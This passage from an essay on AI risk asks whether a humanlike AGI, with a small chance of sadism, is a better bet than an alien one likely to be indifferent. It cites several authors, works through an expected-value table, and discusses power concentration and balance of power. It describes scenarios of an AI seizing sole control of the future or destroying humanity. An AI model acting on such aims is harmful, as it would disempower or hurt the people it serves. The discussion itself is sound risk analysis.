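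They admit the evidence is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for wickedness in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or ideology may explain more than any leader's personality. But their concern holds even if institutions and armies mattered more than Stalin's character did, because a single mind could need neither, and its character would then be the main influence.

An indifferent mind may kill everyone because they are in the way, but then nobody is left to suffer. A sadistic mind needs its victims alive and conscious because killing them all would end what it enjoys, and with more power it could create more of them. It would also be harder to bargain with. A selfish ruler who runs a cruel factory might accept a kinder method if somebody made it cheap enough, but a sadist would refuse because he wants the suffering itself.

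Indifference can also cause enormous suffering, so the contrast isn't perfect. Farmers keep billions of animals in miserable conditions without wishing them any harm. A machine that found suffering minds useful for some purpose might create them in huge numbers. But it would have no reason to add suffering beyond what the purpose required.

Sadism isn't the only motive for wanting others to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people for ever, separately chose "forever" as the right length for unbearable punishment, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. They made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

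Respondents to such a survey face no consequences for their answers, and many of these people would surely recoil from carrying out the punishment. Still, the figures suggest that people may want to inflict suffering much more often because they think it is right than because they enjoy it. A builder who removed all sadism from the reward function could still get a vengeful AGI if it learned a vengeful morality. The essay also argues that fanatics would resist the long reflection that might otherwise soften their values.

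AI could become malicious even if it isn't modelled on humans. Althaus and Baumann note that cruelty may have evolved because it sometimes helped people win, and that training AIs against one another could favour similar traits. They also warn that AI modelled on the brain could inherit malevolent traits, so its designers should find out what produces these traits in people.

### Whether secure power would make a ruler kinder

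Seth Herd, who worked with Jilk, is more hopeful about human rulers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that most historical cruelty had practical causes. King Leopold's agents brutalised the Congo for rubber, and Russian landowners demanded the most from their serfs when facing ruin. Rulers also feared murder, and frightened advisers lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need other people's labour or fear rivals, and could get the truth by asking.

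Most people care a little about strangers, and Herd thinks that would be enough for a good outcome once generosity required almost no sacrifice. He also expects the ruler to grow kinder over decades of safety, honest advice and criticism. He estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the person who takes control is extremely sadistic or lacks empathy, which he thinks would lead to a truly horrible future.

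His opponent in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, who writes as cousin_it, doubts that a comfortable ruler would ever ask for moral improvement. The dispute depends on whether the yearly chance of such a request stays steady or falls over time. If it stays at 5 per cent, the ruler has a 99 per cent chance of making the request within a century. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves each year as he settles into his habits, the total chance stays below 10 per cent however long he lives.

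Herd's good point about scarcity offers one explanation for why power made student leaders more selfish in experiments where they could enrich themselves only at their followers' expense. But his optimism depends on the AGI starting with at least a little concern for others. If the builders of a brain-like AGI had left out compassion, it would have no concern for others that security could bring out.

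### A small chance of malice

Whether a humanlike mind is a better bet than an alien one depends on the odds of each outcome and on how bad a malicious mind's future would be. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a future that an indifferent mind has emptied of people is worth 0. A malicious mind would produce a future worth −*m*, where *m* is how much worse that future is than the empty one.

Suppose the builders have two designs. The humanlike one has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, the low end of Herd's range, and is otherwise good. The alien one has a 20 per cent chance of being indifferent and is otherwise good. Their expected values are

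humanlike design = 0.99 − 0.01*m*

alien design = 0.80

| *m* | Humanlike design | Alien design | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | Humanlike |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Humanlike |
| 19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.80 | Alien |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.80 | Alien |

With *m* at 50, the humanlike design's 1 per cent chance of malice outweighs the alien design's 20 per cent chance of indifference. The alien design is better whenever *m* is above 19, but that threshold depends heavily on the odds. If the humanlike design's chance of malice were 10 per cent, the threshold would fall to 1. If instead the alien design were 90 per cent likely to be indifferent, which is closer to what Byrnes expects by default, the threshold would rise to 89. If competitive training gave the alien design a 0.5 per cent chance of malice in addition to its 20 per cent chance of indifference, the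 threshold would be 39.

Nobody can measure *m*, but it depends on the share of resources the mind would spend on cruelty and on how heavily suffering weighs against an equal amount of happiness. A tyrant who tormented a few thousand enemies and neglected everything else would have a tiny *m*. For a tyrant who filled galaxies with victims, *m* could be 1 if you weigh happiness and suffering equally, and 100 or more if you think extreme suffering is far worse than happiness is good.

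Anyone who sets *m* at 99 must regard a 99 per cent chance of a good future and a 1 per cent chance of malice as no better than certain extinction. Some people accept this because they think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Others will conclude that they have set *m* too high. There is no reliable estimate of how common sadism is, even among people, so the 1 per cent is as uncertain as *m*.

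The same sums show how much extra risk of indifference it might be worth accepting to leave spite out of the reward function. Suppose that leaving it out would cut the humanlike design's chance of malice from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but make indifference more likely. The builders should then accept up to 46 percentage points of extra risk of indifference if *m* is 50, but less than 2 if *m* is 1.

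### Whether anyone could stop it

All these figures are based on the assumption that a single mind controls the future. Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from that concentration of power, whoever holds it. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections keep any one of them from becoming a dictator. He therefore suggests treating AI alignment partly as a problem about the balance of power.

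A balance of power isn't enough by itself. If one AI wanted staples and another wanted thumbtacks, they might strike a bargain that was fair to both but left no room for people. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule.

One reader objected that if it were dangerous to share the world with powerful minds whose values differ from ours, ordinary population growth would be dangerous too, and it isn't. Another replied that most newcomers care about other people to some extent and follow basic norms even when nobody is watching. A society can survive a small callous minority, but a population of almost entirely callous people would be a catastrophe. The first reader answered that selfish people also obey laws and trade honestly, because they might be caught. That is true only while they can be caught, so a balance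 of power matters more as the minds within it become less kind.

Herd fears the opposite danger. Unlike a rifle, an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons gives its owner power that is neither small nor fixed. The more people control such AIs, the more likely it is that one of them is vicious enough to use an AI for mass destruction. His objection is strongest where attack is easier than defence.

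Where defence is possible, a balance of power requires minds that can disagree, which a million copies of one malicious AGI probably would not.
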